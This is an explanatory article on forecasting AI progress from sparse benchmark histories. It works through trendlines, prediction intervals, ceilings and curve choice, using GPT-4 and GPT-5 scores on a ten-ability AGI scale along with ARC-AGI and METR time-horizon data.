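# Forecasting AI progress from few scores: fitting trendlines and simulating observed jumps

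## Capability scores and their short histories

AI forecasters try to estimate when AI systems will gain abilities they do not yet have. They often use the test scores and release dates of past systems to estimate when a future system will reach a higher score. With hundreds of dated results, this is fairly ordinary statistics. But some of the broadest measures of AI ability have results for only one or two systems, and it is much less clear what forecasters can learn from so few.

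A forecaster with only a few scores can fit a *trendline*, a line or curve through the past totals, and find the date when it reaches the target score. The forecaster can instead run a simulation that starts from the latest scores and adds to each ability's score an increase drawn at random from past increases. Repeating this many times shows how long it usually takes to reach the target.

A good test case for both methods is a set of ten pairs of scores for OpenAI's GPT-4 (released in March 2023) and GPT-5 (August 2025).

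### Ten abilities, ten points each

The forecasting question for these scores comes from *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025): when will a company publicly release a model that scores above 95 percent on a particular scale of artificial general intelligence (AGI)? Adam Khoja, who helped write the scale, gave a 50 percent chance of this by the end of 2028 and 80 percent by the end of 2030. He and Laura Hiscott had judged how hard each remaining gap would be to close. The dates are his own estimate, building on those judgments, and the article contains no formula for converting scores into years.

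Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) introduced the scale in *A Definition of AGI*. They define AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. To make this testable, they borrow the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence from psychology. The theory grew out of about a century of factor analysis, a statistical technique for finding which tests people tend to do well or badly on together. Psychologists who use the theory treat such a cluster of tests as a sign of one broad ability. They put general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning or memory under it, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom.

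Hendrycks and colleagues took ten broad abilities, adapted human tests for each, and gave every ability 10 points, so that a system that passes everything scores 100. These are their results, with the names of the abilities shortened:

| Ability | What the tests cover | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Common sense, science, social science, history, culture | 8 | 9 | 1 |
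| Reading and writing | Letters and words, comprehension, composition, English usage | 6 | 10 | 4 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability, calculus | 4 | 10 | 6 |
| Reasoning | Unfamiliar problems: deduction, induction, planning, reading other minds | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and manipulating text, sounds and images | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Memory storage | Learning new things from experience and keeping them | 0 | 0 | 0 |
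| Memory retrieval | Recalling stored knowledge fluently and without inventing facts | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Vision | Perceiving, generating and reasoning about images and video | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Hearing | Speech, voice, rhythm, music | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Speed | Quick reading, writing, sums, reactions, pointer movements | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** | **30** |

GPT-5's total has been reported as both 57 and 58. In one version of the paper, the abstract and summary table give 58, with 5 points for working memory. But the detailed working-memory results in the same version are 2 points for text, none for sound, 1 for images and 1 for tasks that mix the senses, which makes 4 and brings the sum of the ten scores to 57. The paper's discussion, Khoja and Hiscott's article and the website where Hendrycks and colleagues present the framework also give 57, so 57 is the figure to use in calculations.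 Some later work, such as Fourati's *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025), uses 58.

A *capability score* is a system's score on one ability, here from 0 to 10, and the *total score* is the sum of the ten capability scores. The dated scores of successive systems form a *score history*, which is *sparse* when it covers only a few systems. The history here has two dates, about 29 months apart. A *jump* is the change in one capability score from one scored system to the next, so the last column of the table holds ten jumps, three of them zero. The *ceiling* is the highest score the scale allows. GPT-5 has already reached it in reading and writing and in mathematics, so a later system that is far better at mathematics will still get a 10.

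GPT-5 is 43 points short of 100, and 10 of those points are for memory storage. A system that cannot retain anything new can score at most 90, even with full marks on everything else, and would need at least 5 of the storage points to reach 95. Hendrycks and colleagues use the example of a system with a total of 90 and a zero for storage to warn that a total can mislead. They compare the condition to amnesia and recommend publishing the full profile of scores alongside the total.

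A third of the 30-point rise is a one-time gain from OpenAI adding vision (4 points) and hearing (6 points). GPT-4 was graded as having neither sense.

### Why the history stops at two

The framework is a long list of task descriptions rather than an automated test, so a grader has to find or build a test for each task and then judge the result. Some tasks are quick, but others involve showing the model a film and asking about the plot, checking the next day whether it remembers a conversation, or counting how many circles it can draw with a mouse in a set time. Hendrycks and colleagues also want graders to rephrase questions or switch to similar ones, because AI companies sometimes train on material very close to the tests.

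Graders can always use the best tests of the day, so the scale should age better than a fixed set of questions. But every new score takes a good deal of work and requires judgement. The framework's designers expect different people to arrive at different estimates, and leave it to readers to decide whether a grader was reasonable. These differences would mostly average out in a history of fifty systems, but with only two, a disagreement of a couple of points directly affects the forecast.

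Automatic benchmarks avoid the labour, but their makers keep replacing them. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, publishes an Intelligence Index built from several tests. It replaced three of them for version 4.0, and according to The Decoder the top models then peaked at 50 points, compared with 73 on the previous version. VentureBeat explains that the change was meant to restore headroom, because a test no longer separates the leading models once they all score in the nineties. Anyone who joined the two versions into one history would see a fall of 23 points even though no model had got worse.

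Rescoring the old systems on the new tests would repair the break, but only if the old systems are still available. Developers retire models, and outsiders cannot test a retired model that was never released for download.

The resulting gaps appear in the data behind *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), which cover 39 models from February 2019 to December 2025 and 14 benchmarks. Models from before 2023 have no scores on tests that did not exist yet. Models from after 2024 often have none on older tests, because nobody routinely reports those any more. Only 19 models have scores on all five tests in a core set. Excluding GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, raises the count to 22.

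No one seems to have published scores on the ten abilities for a model newer than GPT-5. In August 2026, the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still showed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. A chart in Fourati includes a curve labeled "GPT-6?", but it is hypothetical and shows GPT-5's own scores with memory storage raised from 0 to 3 points. For actual newer models, such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, Fourati used 17 other benchmarks.

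The real GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, and the debate over whether it is AGI has drawn on other tests. The best known is ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle environments. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports two scores for Astra on it: 62.7 percent with the benchmark's neutral test software, and 99.9 percent with a special adapter that, among other things, preserves the model's reasoning between requests. Anyone who graded Astra on the ten abilities would also have to choose a set-up. GPT-5 answered in "Auto" mode, where the product decides how much to reason. The choice of set-up might well change Astra's total more than a grader's judgement does.

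Some abilities may have no usable scores yet. The AGI Society reviewed the published evidence on Astra and, according to Diario TI's *¿Es GPT-6 Astra una AGI?*, found no comparable tests for certain capabilities. An untested ability should be recorded as blank, not zero. It would be a mistake to fill the blanks with guesses and treat the result as a third data point. If they are left empty, however, any forecast from the table starts from the state of AI in August 2025.

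### The OECD's five levels

The AI Capability Indicators from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, have an even shorter record. They rate AI on nine abilities, including language, problem solving and vision, using five levels, the fifth of which represents roughly human performance. The first ratings describe AI as of November 2024. A single round of ratings contains no jumps, so it is not enough to fit a trendline or run a simulation. A second round would give one jump per ability, but many of those jumps could easily be zero, since going up one level means crossing a quarter of the scale.

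The OECD rates the state of the art, but Hendrycks and colleagues grade particular models, so their score history includes one company's weaknesses. In memory retrieval, for example, both OpenAI models score 4 and lose points for inventing facts, so the table shows a jump of zero. Khoja and Hiscott point out that Anthropic's Claude models invent facts far less often. If the 2025 entry had been a Claude model, that jump might have been positive, and perhaps some other jump would have been smaller.

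### How much ability is in a point

A five-level scale is ordinal, meaning that it ranks systems but the gaps between levels need not be equal. The step from level 2 to level 3 may differ from the step from 4 to 5 in difficulty, research effort or years. The same is true of the points on a scale from 0 to 10, even though it resembles a temperature scale, where every degree Celsius is the same size.

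For example, moving a mouse pointer quickly and accurately is worth 1 point in the speed tests, while the ability to link new pieces of information and keep them linked is worth 4 in memory storage. No model had that ability when the scale appeared. Khoja and Hiscott expect ordinary engineering to deliver the missing points for speed, but they think storage needs a breakthrough on the scale of the one that produced the first reasoning models in 2024. If they are right, models will probably take longer to gain a point in storage than a point in speed.

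A low score can also hide a lot of progress. GPT-5 gets 0 of the 2 points for visual reasoning, the same as GPT-4. But on part of SPACE, a test of spatial reasoning, Khoja and Hiscott report 43.8 percent for GPT-4o, a model from May 2024, and 70.8 percent for GPT-5, against a human average of 88.9 percent. More than half of the gap between GPT-4o and the human average closed in about fifteen months, and the capability score doesn't reflect this. A full score can hide progress too. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both have full marks for working memory in text, although GPT-5 handles much longer documents. Hendrycks and colleagues note that this improvement shows up under reading instead.

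Then there is the question of how to combine the ten scores. Hendrycks and colleagues weight the abilities equally in order to favour breadth, and they grant that other weights could be reasonable. Fourati objects to the averaging itself, on the ground that a brilliant score in mathematics should not make up for having no memory. The alternative is a family of averages

$$M_p = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

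where $s_i$ are the $n$ capability scores and $p$ sets how far strengths may offset weaknesses. At $p = 1$ this is the plain average. As $p$ falls, the low scores drag the result down harder. For $p = 0$ Fourati uses the geometric mean, in which one multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root. Averaging over all values of $p$ from −1 to 1 gives GPT-4 a 7 and GPT-5 a 24, where the plain average gives 27 and 58. By the plain average GPT-5 is past the halfway mark. By Fourati's measure it has not covered a quarter of the way.

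The objection seems right to me, given what people mean by general intelligence, but the remedy has a technical problem. A geometric mean is zero if any score is zero, so Fourati replaces each zero with one millionth. With scores written as fractions of 1, this gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16 percent, but using one thousandth instead would give 31 percent. The formula also determines how much the hypothetical model's 3 points for storage raise its overall score: the plain average rises from 58 to 61, and the geometric mean from 16 to 55.

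Forecasting a date requires assumptions beyond those in any of these formulas. Measuring progress by subtracting 27 from 57 treats points as interchangeable. Converting that progress into years also assumes that models will gain the remaining points about as fast as they gained the earlier ones, but they may well have gained the easy points first.

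## Fitting a straight line to a few scores

A forecaster who accepts that conversion of points into years can draw a straight line through the past totals and see where it reaches 95. The only inputs are a release date and a total score for each system. (A separate line for each ability is possible too, and so is a curve.)

### How least squares picks a line

Three or more scores rarely lie on one straight line, so the forecaster has to choose a line that passes near them. The usual method, least squares, picks the line that minimizes the sum of the squared vertical gaps between the scores and the line. Squaring stops gaps above the line from cancelling gaps below it. It also gives large gaps extra weight, so one gap of 4 points counts as much as sixteen gaps of 1 point.

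Let $x_i$ be the release date of system $i$, in years since some starting date, and $y_i$ its total score. A bar marks an average. The least-squares line is $y = a + bx$, with

$$b = \frac{\sum (x_i-\bar x)(y_i-\bar y)}{\sum (x_i-\bar x)^2}, \qquad a = \bar y - b\,\bar x$$

The slope $b$ is the pace of progress in points per year, and the intercept $a$ is the height of the line on the starting date. The formula for $b$ multiplies each score by the distance of its date from the average date. The earliest and latest systems therefore have the most influence on the slope, and a system released on the average date has none.

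To find the crossing date, set the line equal to 95 and solve for the date:

$$x^* = \frac{95-a}{b}$$

### The line through GPT-4 and GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023 and GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, 877 days (2.40 years) later. The total rose from 27 to 57 in that time, or 12.5 points a year. With only two scores, least squares gives the line through both. If we count years from GPT-4's release, $a$ is 27 and $x^*$ is (95 − 27) / 12.5 = 5.44 years, which falls in August 2028.

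This is a little earlier than Khoja's even-odds date, the end of 2028. In a note to a later repost of Khoja and Hiscott, he wrote that the latest models had made him more confident in his forecast. But he had already seen the same two totals when he made the forecast, so its agreement with the line isn't much of a check on the line.

The line also passes 90 (in March 2028) without slowing down, although no system can get beyond that total without points for memory storage.

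The date depends heavily on the grading. Here is what happens to it under different totals:

| GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Points per year | Line reaches 95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 | 57 | 12.5 | August 2028 |
| 27 | 58 | 12.9 | June 2028 |
| 32 | 52 | 8.3 | October 2030 |
| 22 | 62 | 16.7 | August 2027 |

The last two rows change each total by 5 points, half of what a single ability is worth, and this spreads the crossing date over more than three years. The slower pace delays the date by about 26 months, but the faster pace brings it forward by only 13. This is because the wait equals the remaining points divided by the slope, so lowering the slope lengthens the wait more than raising it by the same amount shortens it.

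The second row uses the other total for GPT-5 from Hendrycks and colleagues. The extra point brings the date forward by about two months. An extra point for GPT-4 would delay it by a little over one month. Both scores affect the slope, but GPT-5's matters more because it also affects the number of points still to gain.

If one generous grader gives both systems a point too many, the two errors partly cancel and the date moves by only a month. The error is larger if a strict grader scores one system and a lenient grader scores the other. So a forecaster who adds a new system to the history should, if possible, have whoever grades it regrade the old ones.

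### Why two scores give no margin of error

The gap between a score and the fitted line is called a residual. Statisticians use the residuals to estimate how far scores typically stray from the trend:

$$s^2 = \frac{\sum (y_i - a - b x_i)^2}{n-2}$$

Here $n$ is the number of scores. The formula divides by $n-2$ rather than $n$ because the forecaster has used the scores to choose two numbers, $a$ and $b$, which leaves only $n-2$ independent pieces of information about error.

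A straight line passes exactly through any two points, so with only two scores, both residuals are zero and $s^2$ is zero divided by zero. The fit is as perfect for 27 and 57 as it is for 32 and 52, or for two random numbers. Any margin of error has to come from outside the data. The 5 points in the table above, for example, are a guess about how much graders might disagree.

### Adding a third score

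Suppose someone had graded a model released 1.2 years after GPT-4, around May 2024, and given it 45. (The score is invented.) The average date is then 1.2 years, the average score is 43, and

$$b = \frac{(-1.2)(-16) + (0)(2) + (1.2)(14)}{1.2^2 + 0^2 + 1.2^2} = \frac{36}{2.88} = 12.5$$

The slope doesn't change, because the new model came out at the average date. The intercept rises from 27 to 28, and the crossing date moves from August to July 2028.

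The line passes through 28, 43 and 58, so the residuals are −1, +2 and −1. Their squares add up to 6, so $s$ is the square root of 6 / 1, or 2.45 points, which looks like a very good fit.

A *prediction interval* is the range in which a new score should fall with a stated probability if the model is right. For a system released at date $x_0$, the interval is

$$a + b x_0 \;\pm\; t_{n-2}\; s\,\sqrt{1+\frac{1}{n}+\frac{(x_0-\bar x)^2}{\sum (x_i-\bar x)^2}}$$

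The 1 under the square root accounts for the scatter of the new score itself. The $1/n$ covers uncertainty about the height of the line, and the last term covers uncertainty about its slope. The last term grows with distance from the past data because a small error in slope produces a larger error in the forecast the further the line is extended.

The multiplier $t_{n-2}$ comes from Student's t-distribution, which accounts for $s$ being an estimate. For a 95 percent interval, it is 12.7 with three scores, 4.3 with four and 3.2 with five, and it approaches 1.96 as the number of scores grows.

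The value for three scores is so large because $s$ then depends on a single independent deviation, which may be small by chance. If the invented score had been 42.5 instead of 45, $s$ would have been one sixth as large and the interval about one sixth as wide. At exactly 42, the interval would have had no width. The multiplier compensates for this over many hypothetical repetitions, but a forecaster with one set of three scores can't tell whether $s$ is small by chance in that set.

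At the date when the line reaches 95, the calculation gives

$$95 \pm 12.7 \times 2.45 \times 2.71 \approx 95 \pm 84$$

The interval runs from 11 to 179, on a scale that stops at 100. So the line is almost useless for predicting the score of a system released in 2028, even though it fits all three scores to within 2 points.

The line's predictions are very uncertain well before 2028. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, the same line gives a total of about 71, plus or minus 55. If someone graded Astra on the ten abilities, any score from 17 to 100 would be consistent with the line, and only a score below 17 would refute it.

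### Why the crossing date can have no upper limit

A prediction interval gives a range of scores for one date, but the forecaster wants a range of dates for one score. It is tempting to divide the 84 points by 12.5 points a year and report July 2028 plus or minus about seven years. That treats the slope as known, and it isn't. Its own 95 percent confidence interval is

$$12.5 \pm 12.7 \times \frac{2.45}{\sqrt{2.88}} \approx 12.5 \pm 18.3$$

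or from about −6 to 31 points a year. This range includes zero, and a flat line at the height of today's scores never reaches 95.

The statistician Edgar Fieller worked out how to handle this in the mid-twentieth century. His theorem gives a confidence interval for the ratio of two uncertain quantities, and the crossing date is such a ratio, $(95-a)/b$. In effect, the method goes through every possible date $x_0$ and keeps those at which the true line could plausibly be at 95:

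$$|a + b x_0 - 95| \;\le\; t_{n-2}\; s\,\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}+\frac{(x_0-\bar x)^2}{\sum (x_i-\bar x)^2}}$$

(The 1 under the square root has gone because the question is now where the line is, not where a single new score will land.)

The left side is the distance between the fitted line and 95, and the right side is the margin of error. Far into the future in the three-score example, the distance grows by 12.5 points a year and the margin by about 18.3. Because the margin grows faster, no date is late enough to rule out. This happens whenever the confidence interval for the slope includes zero.

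In the example, the method keeps every date from the end of November 2025 onward. It also keeps every date before September 2015, because a *falling* line that fits the three scores could have been at 95 then. A forecaster can reasonably discard the falling lines, because the best AI systems don't get worse over time. But the nearly flat lines remain, so the interval still has no end.

More scores help quickly at first. The table below keeps the fitted line and the scatter of 2.45 points from the example but imagines more systems, evenly spaced over the same 2.4 years:

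| Scores | t-value | Interval for a new score where the line reaches 95 | 95 percent interval for the crossing date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12.7 | ± 84 points | No upper limit |
| 4 | 4.3 | ± 27 points | March 2027 to April 2032 |
| 5 | 3.2 | ± 19 points | July 2027 to August 2030 |

Even with five tidy scores, the interval extends from about one year before July 2028 to about two years after it. Every number in the table depends on progress following a straight line, with independent, roughly bell-shaped errors.

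### What a good fit can hide

The usual measure of fit is $R^2$, the share of the variation in the scores that the line accounts for. In the three-score example it is 0.987 out of 1, but almost any series that keeps rising gets a high $R^2$. If the middle score had been 33, the total would have risen by 6 points in the first half of the period and 24 in the second. The straight line would still have an $R^2$ of 0.89 despite this sharp acceleration.

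A line can also fit well even if the forecaster chose its start or end point badly. The two-score line ends at GPT-5's release. OpenAI had released o3, a strong reasoning model, in April 2025, but nobody graded it on the ten abilities. If o3 would already have scored 57, the 30-point gain took 25 months rather than 29, and the line reaches 95 in December 2027 instead of August 2028.

Longer histories have this problem as well. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures the length of the tasks a model can complete half the time, based on how long they take a skilled person. According to Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), this length doubled about every 185 days in 2024 and about every 135 days in 2025. A tenfold increase takes about 20 months at the first pace and 15 at the second. A forecaster could prefer the recent pace because it reflects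 current methods, or the longer record because one year is too short to tell a change of pace from noise, and the fit doesn't show which choice is right.

The extreme case is a line through only the latest two scores. In the summer of 2026, GPT-5.6 scored 7.8 percent on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles, three months after GPT-5.5 scored 0.43 percent. The newsletter writer Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, remarked that extending the line "the way the AI guys like to do" would see the benchmark saturated by the end of the year. But a straight line through those two scores rises by about 2.5 points a month and takes nearly three more years to reach 95 percent. A forecast of 2026 has to assume that the score keeps multiplying by the same factor. In September, Astra scored 62.7 percent with the neutral software, when the straight line was still below 20.

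Which systems to include can matter as much as which dates to use. For a long time, OpenAI's GPT models scored at or near zero on ARC-AGI-2, the previous version of the puzzles. A line through GPT-3, GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 would have been practically flat. It would have fit very well by the usual measures of error, with tiny residuals and very narrow prediction intervals, but it would have forecast scores near zero indefinitely. Scores first began to rise with the company's reasoning models, which this series leaves out. By the time of GPT-5.6, Alberto reported a score above 90 percent.

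Most score histories contain only notable models, because those are the ones people test. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, publishes an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro (June 2025) scores 146.2, Gemini 3 Flash (December 2025) scores 150.7, and Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 2026) scores 155.1. A line from 2.5 Pro to 3 Flash rises about 9 points a year, while a line from 2.5 Pro to 3.1 Pro rises about 13. Flash models are Google's faster and cheaper ones, so there is a good argument for leaving 3 Flash out of a history of the best models. But the forecaster has to make that argument, because leaving it out raises the slope by nearly half.

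OpenAI in effect chose which models to compare on the ten-ability scale, because it decided which model to call GPT-5. It presumably wanted a large improvement before using that name. The 30-point rise therefore measures progress between two models that OpenAI picked as milestones.

Keeping only the record-holders at each date causes a subtler error. Every score depends partly on luck, such as the wording of the questions or the mood of the grader, and lucky systems are more likely to hold the record. The record scores are therefore a bit too high at every date. If the number of systems tested grows each year, this error grows too, and the slope will also be too steep.

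Finally, the formulas for the intervals require independent errors. If one system scores above the line, the next should be no more or less likely to do so. Errors for AI systems usually aren't independent, because developers build each model with much of the data, code and know-how that went into the last, so a company that gets ahead of the trend tends to stay ahead for a while. Grading can also link the errors, since a strict grader tends to stay strict.

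When errors are related in this way, ten scores contain less information than ten independent ones. As a rule of thumb for estimating an average, if each error has a correlation of 0.5 with the one before it, and the correlation halves with each further step, a long series contains about as much information as a third as many independent scores. Thirty scores would then count as about ten. Neighbouring errors also tend to point the same way and pull the fitted line towards them, so the scores stay close to it. The usual formulas estimate uncertainty from the distance between the scores and the line, so they give intervals that are too narrow. A forecaster can measure the correlation and correct for it with a long history of scores, but not with only three.

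### The case for the straight line

A straight line can still be useful, mainly because it relies on only one assumption, that the average pace will continue, and readers can easily see what it is. A more elaborate model needs estimates of how fast companies will buy chips, how much algorithms will improve, or when someone will solve memory storage. A few scores aren't enough to estimate all of these, so most of the numbers would have to come from the forecaster's opinions.

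It is also easy to check and to argue with. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, fitted a trend to the difficulty of the tasks that AI models could complete with 80 percent success between 2019 and 2025. They found a doubling time of about seven months and extended it to 2030, by which time AI would be roughly 200 times as capable as GPT-5. (On a logarithmic scale, where each doubling takes up the same space, this trend is a straight line.)

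A reader who thinks a doubling time of eight months is more accurate can recalculate and get about 100 times. With six months, the result is nearly 500. The reader can also object that a model that handles tasks 200 times as long isn't obviously "200 times as capable", and O'Neill and colleagues leave open whether the trend holds for real-world tasks. The weak points of a forecast with thirty hidden settings would be much harder to find.

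A line can be useful to a planner even when its date is unreliable. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) recommends that governments use forecasts to develop scenarios to prepare for, rather than plan around a single date. (Language models wrote most of the first draft of that report for the research organisation RAND, and human researchers checked and revised it.) On that approach, August 2028 is the scenario in which the pace between GPT-4 and GPT-5 continues, and October 2030 is the scenario in which the graders were too harsh on the first model and too generous to the second. Either can be worth planning for even if it isn't the most likely outcome.

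The strongest statistical argument for trendlines is that a long history reduces the effect of any one surprising result. Forecasters argued about this in 2025, after METR published an almost perfectly straight trend in task lengths from GPT-2 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3 then landed well above it. A sceptic suspected overfitting, meaning that the line matched the quirks of the old data too closely to predict new data, because the very first advance after publication was an outlier. A defender replied that the o3 result would be a problem only for someone who drew a new line through the last two points, which nobody had to do. With several more releases, one outlier would hardly matter.

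The defender is right that more scores smooth out errors, provided that there are enough of them. Suppose the last score in a 2.4-year history is 5 points too high. With two scores, the error raises the slope by 2.1 points a year. With three evenly spaced scores, it raises the slope by the same amount, because the middle score has no influence on the slope. The increase falls to 1.0 points a year with ten scores and 0.6 with twenty. A third score on the ten-ability scale would therefore provide no smoothing.

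The defender also granted that companies don't release models on a regular schedule, and that even a solid trend won't reliably predict the date of an advance to within six months. A solid trend's accuracy would still be good enough for many purposes, but a forecaster with only two totals can't come close to it, because moving each total by 5 points can shift the predicted date by two years.

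## Separate lines, ceilings and the choice of curve

A line through the totals ignores most of the table. GPT-4 and GPT-5 have ten pairs of scores, and a forecaster can fit a line to each pair, stop each line at 10 and add up the results. This looks like an improvement, because no system can score more than 10 for an ability. But the new total never reaches 95, or even 80:

| Ability | GPT-5's score | Points per year | Line reaches 10 |
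|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 9 | 0.4 | January 2028 |
| Reading and writing | 10 | 1.7 | Already there |
| Mathematics | 10 | 2.5 | Already there |
| Reasoning | 7 | 2.9 | August 2026 |
| Working memory | 4 | 0.8 | October 2032 |
| Memory storage | 0 | 0 | Never |
| Memory retrieval | 4 | 0 | Never |
| Vision | 4 | 1.7 | March 2029 |
| Hearing | 6 | 2.5 | March 2027 |
| Speed | 3 | 0 | Never |

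Working memory is the last ability to reach 10, in October 2032. Seven abilities then have 10 points each, retrieval has 4, speed has 3 and storage has none, for a total of 77. The total stays at 77 because the three remaining abilities had jumps of zero, so their lines are flat.

### Why the single line gets to 95

Without ceilings, the ten lines would add up to the single line through the totals, because the least-squares slope of a sum is the sum of the slopes. The two forecasts therefore differ only because each of the ten lines stops at 10.

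In August 2028, when the single line reaches 95, the uncapped lines are at 17.6 points out of 10 for mathematics, 15.9 for reasoning, 15.1 for reading and writing, and 13.6 for hearing. About 22 of the 95 points lie above the ceilings, where no system can score them, so the capped lines add up to about 73.

The slope of the total is too steep for the same reason. Of the 30 points between GPT-4 and GPT-5, 10 came from mathematics and from reading and writing, which have now reached their ceilings. If the other abilities keep improving at the same rate, the total rises by 8.3 points a year after GPT-5 rather than 12.5. It slows further each time another ability reaches its ceiling, and from the spring of 2029 it gains less than a point a year.

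The capped lines handle the ceilings correctly, but I wouldn't believe the forecast that some scores will never reach 10. Each flat line depends on a single jump. If the graders had given GPT-4 a 2 for speed instead of a 3, the line for speed would reach 10 in about 2042.

The same method would also have failed badly in 2023. GPT-4 scored 0 in reasoning, vision, hearing and storage. Nobody graded GPT-3 on this scale, but it presumably would have scored 0 in all four too, so separate lines through the two models would have been flat. Reasoning, vision and hearing then gained 17 points between them by GPT-5, more than half of the total rise, so a flat line at 0 doesn't show whether an ability will stay there.

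### A full score is only a lower limit

Ceilings also distort the fitted line. Suppose a forecaster adds a third system, released after another equal interval, that also scores 10 in mathematics, like GPT-5. The least-squares line through 4, 10 and 10 rises by 3 points per interval, half the original pace. Progress in mathematics appears to have slowed, but only because the test has no harder questions.

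One way to handle full scores is to leave out all but the first. Another is censored regression, which treats a score of 10 out of 10 as "10 or more" and finds the line that makes all the scores, including the full ones, most likely. The standard version is called the Tobit model. Both methods give a better estimate of the pace below the ceiling, but neither shows how far above the ceiling a system is.

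### Three curves through the same two totals

The forecaster could instead keep the single total and replace the straight line with a curve. The usual candidates, next to the line, are the exponential and the S-shaped logistic curve:

$$y = a + bt, \qquad y = A\,e^{kt}, \qquad y = \frac{L}{1+e^{-k(t-t_0)}}$$

Here $t$ is time in years. The line adds the same number of points every year. The exponential multiplies the score by the same factor every year, so it gets steeper. The logistic curve starts out like an exponential, rises fastest at the *inflection point* $t_0$, where it reaches half its ceiling $L$, and then levels off.

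All three curves can be fitted with ordinary least squares. For the exponential, the forecaster fits a straight line to the logarithm of the score. For the logistic curve with a known ceiling, the forecaster fits a straight line to the logarithm of $y/(L-y)$, the ratio of points gained to points still missing. With a ceiling of 100, that ratio is 27/73 for GPT-4 and 57/43 for GPT-5, so it grew 3.6-fold in 2.4 years. A score of 95 corresponds to a ratio of 95/5, or 19, which would take another five years to reach at the same rate.

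The table shows what each method gives for GPT-6 Astra and when each reaches 95:

| Method | Total for GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Total reaches 95 |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 80 | March 2027 |
| Straight line | 70 | August 2028 |
| Logistic, ceiling of 100 | 70 | August 2030 |
| Ten capped lines | 66 | Never |

The three curves pass exactly through both totals, so the fit gives no reason to prefer one. A total of around 70 for Astra would count against the exponential, but it would do little to separate the line from the logistic curve. Their predictions for Astra are within half a point of each other, although their dates for reaching 95 are two years apart. They are close at Astra because a logistic curve is nearly straight around its inflection point, which here falls in January 2025, between the two systems.

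The exponential can't be right for long, since it passes 100 a couple of months after it passes 95. The logistic curve stays below the total's ceiling of 100, but it passes the storage limit at 90 as smoothly as the straight line does.

### Why early scores can't identify the curve

Well before the inflection point, the exponential term in the logistic formula is much larger than 1, so the 1 hardly matters:

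$$\frac{L}{1+e^{-k(t-t_0)}} \;\approx\; L\,e^{-kt_0}\,e^{kt}$$

The right side is an exponential. When a logistic curve has reached some fraction of its ceiling, it is below the matching exponential by that same fraction. At 5 points out of 100, it is 5 percent below, so the exponential would be at about 5.3, a difference too small for any grader to detect. At 50 points, the exponential would already be at 100.

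This is worse for a measure without a known ceiling, because the forecaster must also estimate $L$. In the early approximation, $L$ and $t_0$ appear only in the combination $L\,e^{-kt_0}$, so doubling the ceiling and moving the inflection point later by one doubling time leaves the early curve unchanged. Early scores can therefore show how fast a measure is growing but are almost useless for predicting its ceiling.

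### ARC-AGI-2, from 4 percent to 85

In April 2025, participants in an online debate about AGI argued over the first non-zero scores on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. OpenAI's o1 had scored 0.8 percent and o3 had scored 4 percent, roughly a year apart. A sceptic thought they were no basis for a trendline towards AGI. Another participant replied that a fivefold rise in a year is what exponential growth looks like, though he admitted that forecasting from so few points was a cursed endeavour.

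A straight line gaining 3.2 points a year gives a forecast of about 7 percent for February 2026, about ten months later. Fivefold yearly growth gives about 16 percent, and a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100 percent gives about 15 percent. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 84.6 percent that month, a result the benchmark's organisers verified.

The forecasts started from an uncertain score, because the 4 percent was an estimate for a preview version of o3. When scores are this low, small changes in them also have a large effect on the growth factor. If o1 had scored 0.4 percent instead of 0.8, the growth would have been tenfold and the exponential forecast about 30 percent. But no reasonable correction would raise the forecasts to 84.6 percent. Even on the logistic curve's scale, where going from 4 to 15 percent counts as a large gain, progress after April 2025 was more than three times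 as fast as before.

So although the choice of curve more than doubled the forecast, it mattered much less than the change of pace. The best forecast in the debate came from a participant who made it without fitting a trendline. They guessed that models might soon learn to solve such puzzles and then jump to very high scores, because this had happened on many earlier benchmarks.

### METR's exponential and an S-curve

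The best-known dispute about curves concerns METR's measurements of task length, which it calls *time horizons*. Time horizons are more useful than percentage scores for detecting exponential growth because they can in principle keep growing, whereas percentages have to level off at 100.

For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) collected 170 tasks, mostly in software, and measured or estimated how long each takes a skilled person. For each AI model, they fitted a curve showing how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The model's time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50 percent. It was 2 seconds for GPT-2 and about 110 minutes for o3. They fitted a straight line to the logarithms of the horizons and found that the horizon had doubled every 207 days since 2019, with a 95 percent interval from 166 to 240 days.

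Kwa and colleagues found that straight lines and hyperbolas fitted the horizons poorly. They considered curves with more parameters but thought 12 leading models were too few to support them. They also argued, as described above, that the early part of a logistic curve looks exponential and that nobody can predict when or whether growth will level off until it visibly slows.

In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that the data were already compatible with a slowdown. They fitted a logistic curve to 15 leading models, up to GPT-5.1 Codex Max from November 2025. Its inflection point was 6 June 2025, so on this curve the fastest growth had already passed. Its mean squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential.

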